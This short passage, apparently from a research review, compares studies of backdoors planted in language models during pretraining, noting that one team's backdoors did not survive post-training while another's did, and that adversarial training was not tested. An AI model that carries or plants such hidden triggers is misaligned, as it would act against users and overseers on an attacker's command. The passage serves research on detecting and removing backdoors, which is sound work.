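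In this test by Souly and colleagues, the backdoors did not survive post-training, although Hu and colleagues cite it as evidence that such backdoors do. The backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted did survive, perhaps because nothing in their clean post-training was aimed at the attacker's command. Neither team tried adversarial training, so it is unclear whether Hubinger and colleagues' result also holds for backdoors planted in pretraining.
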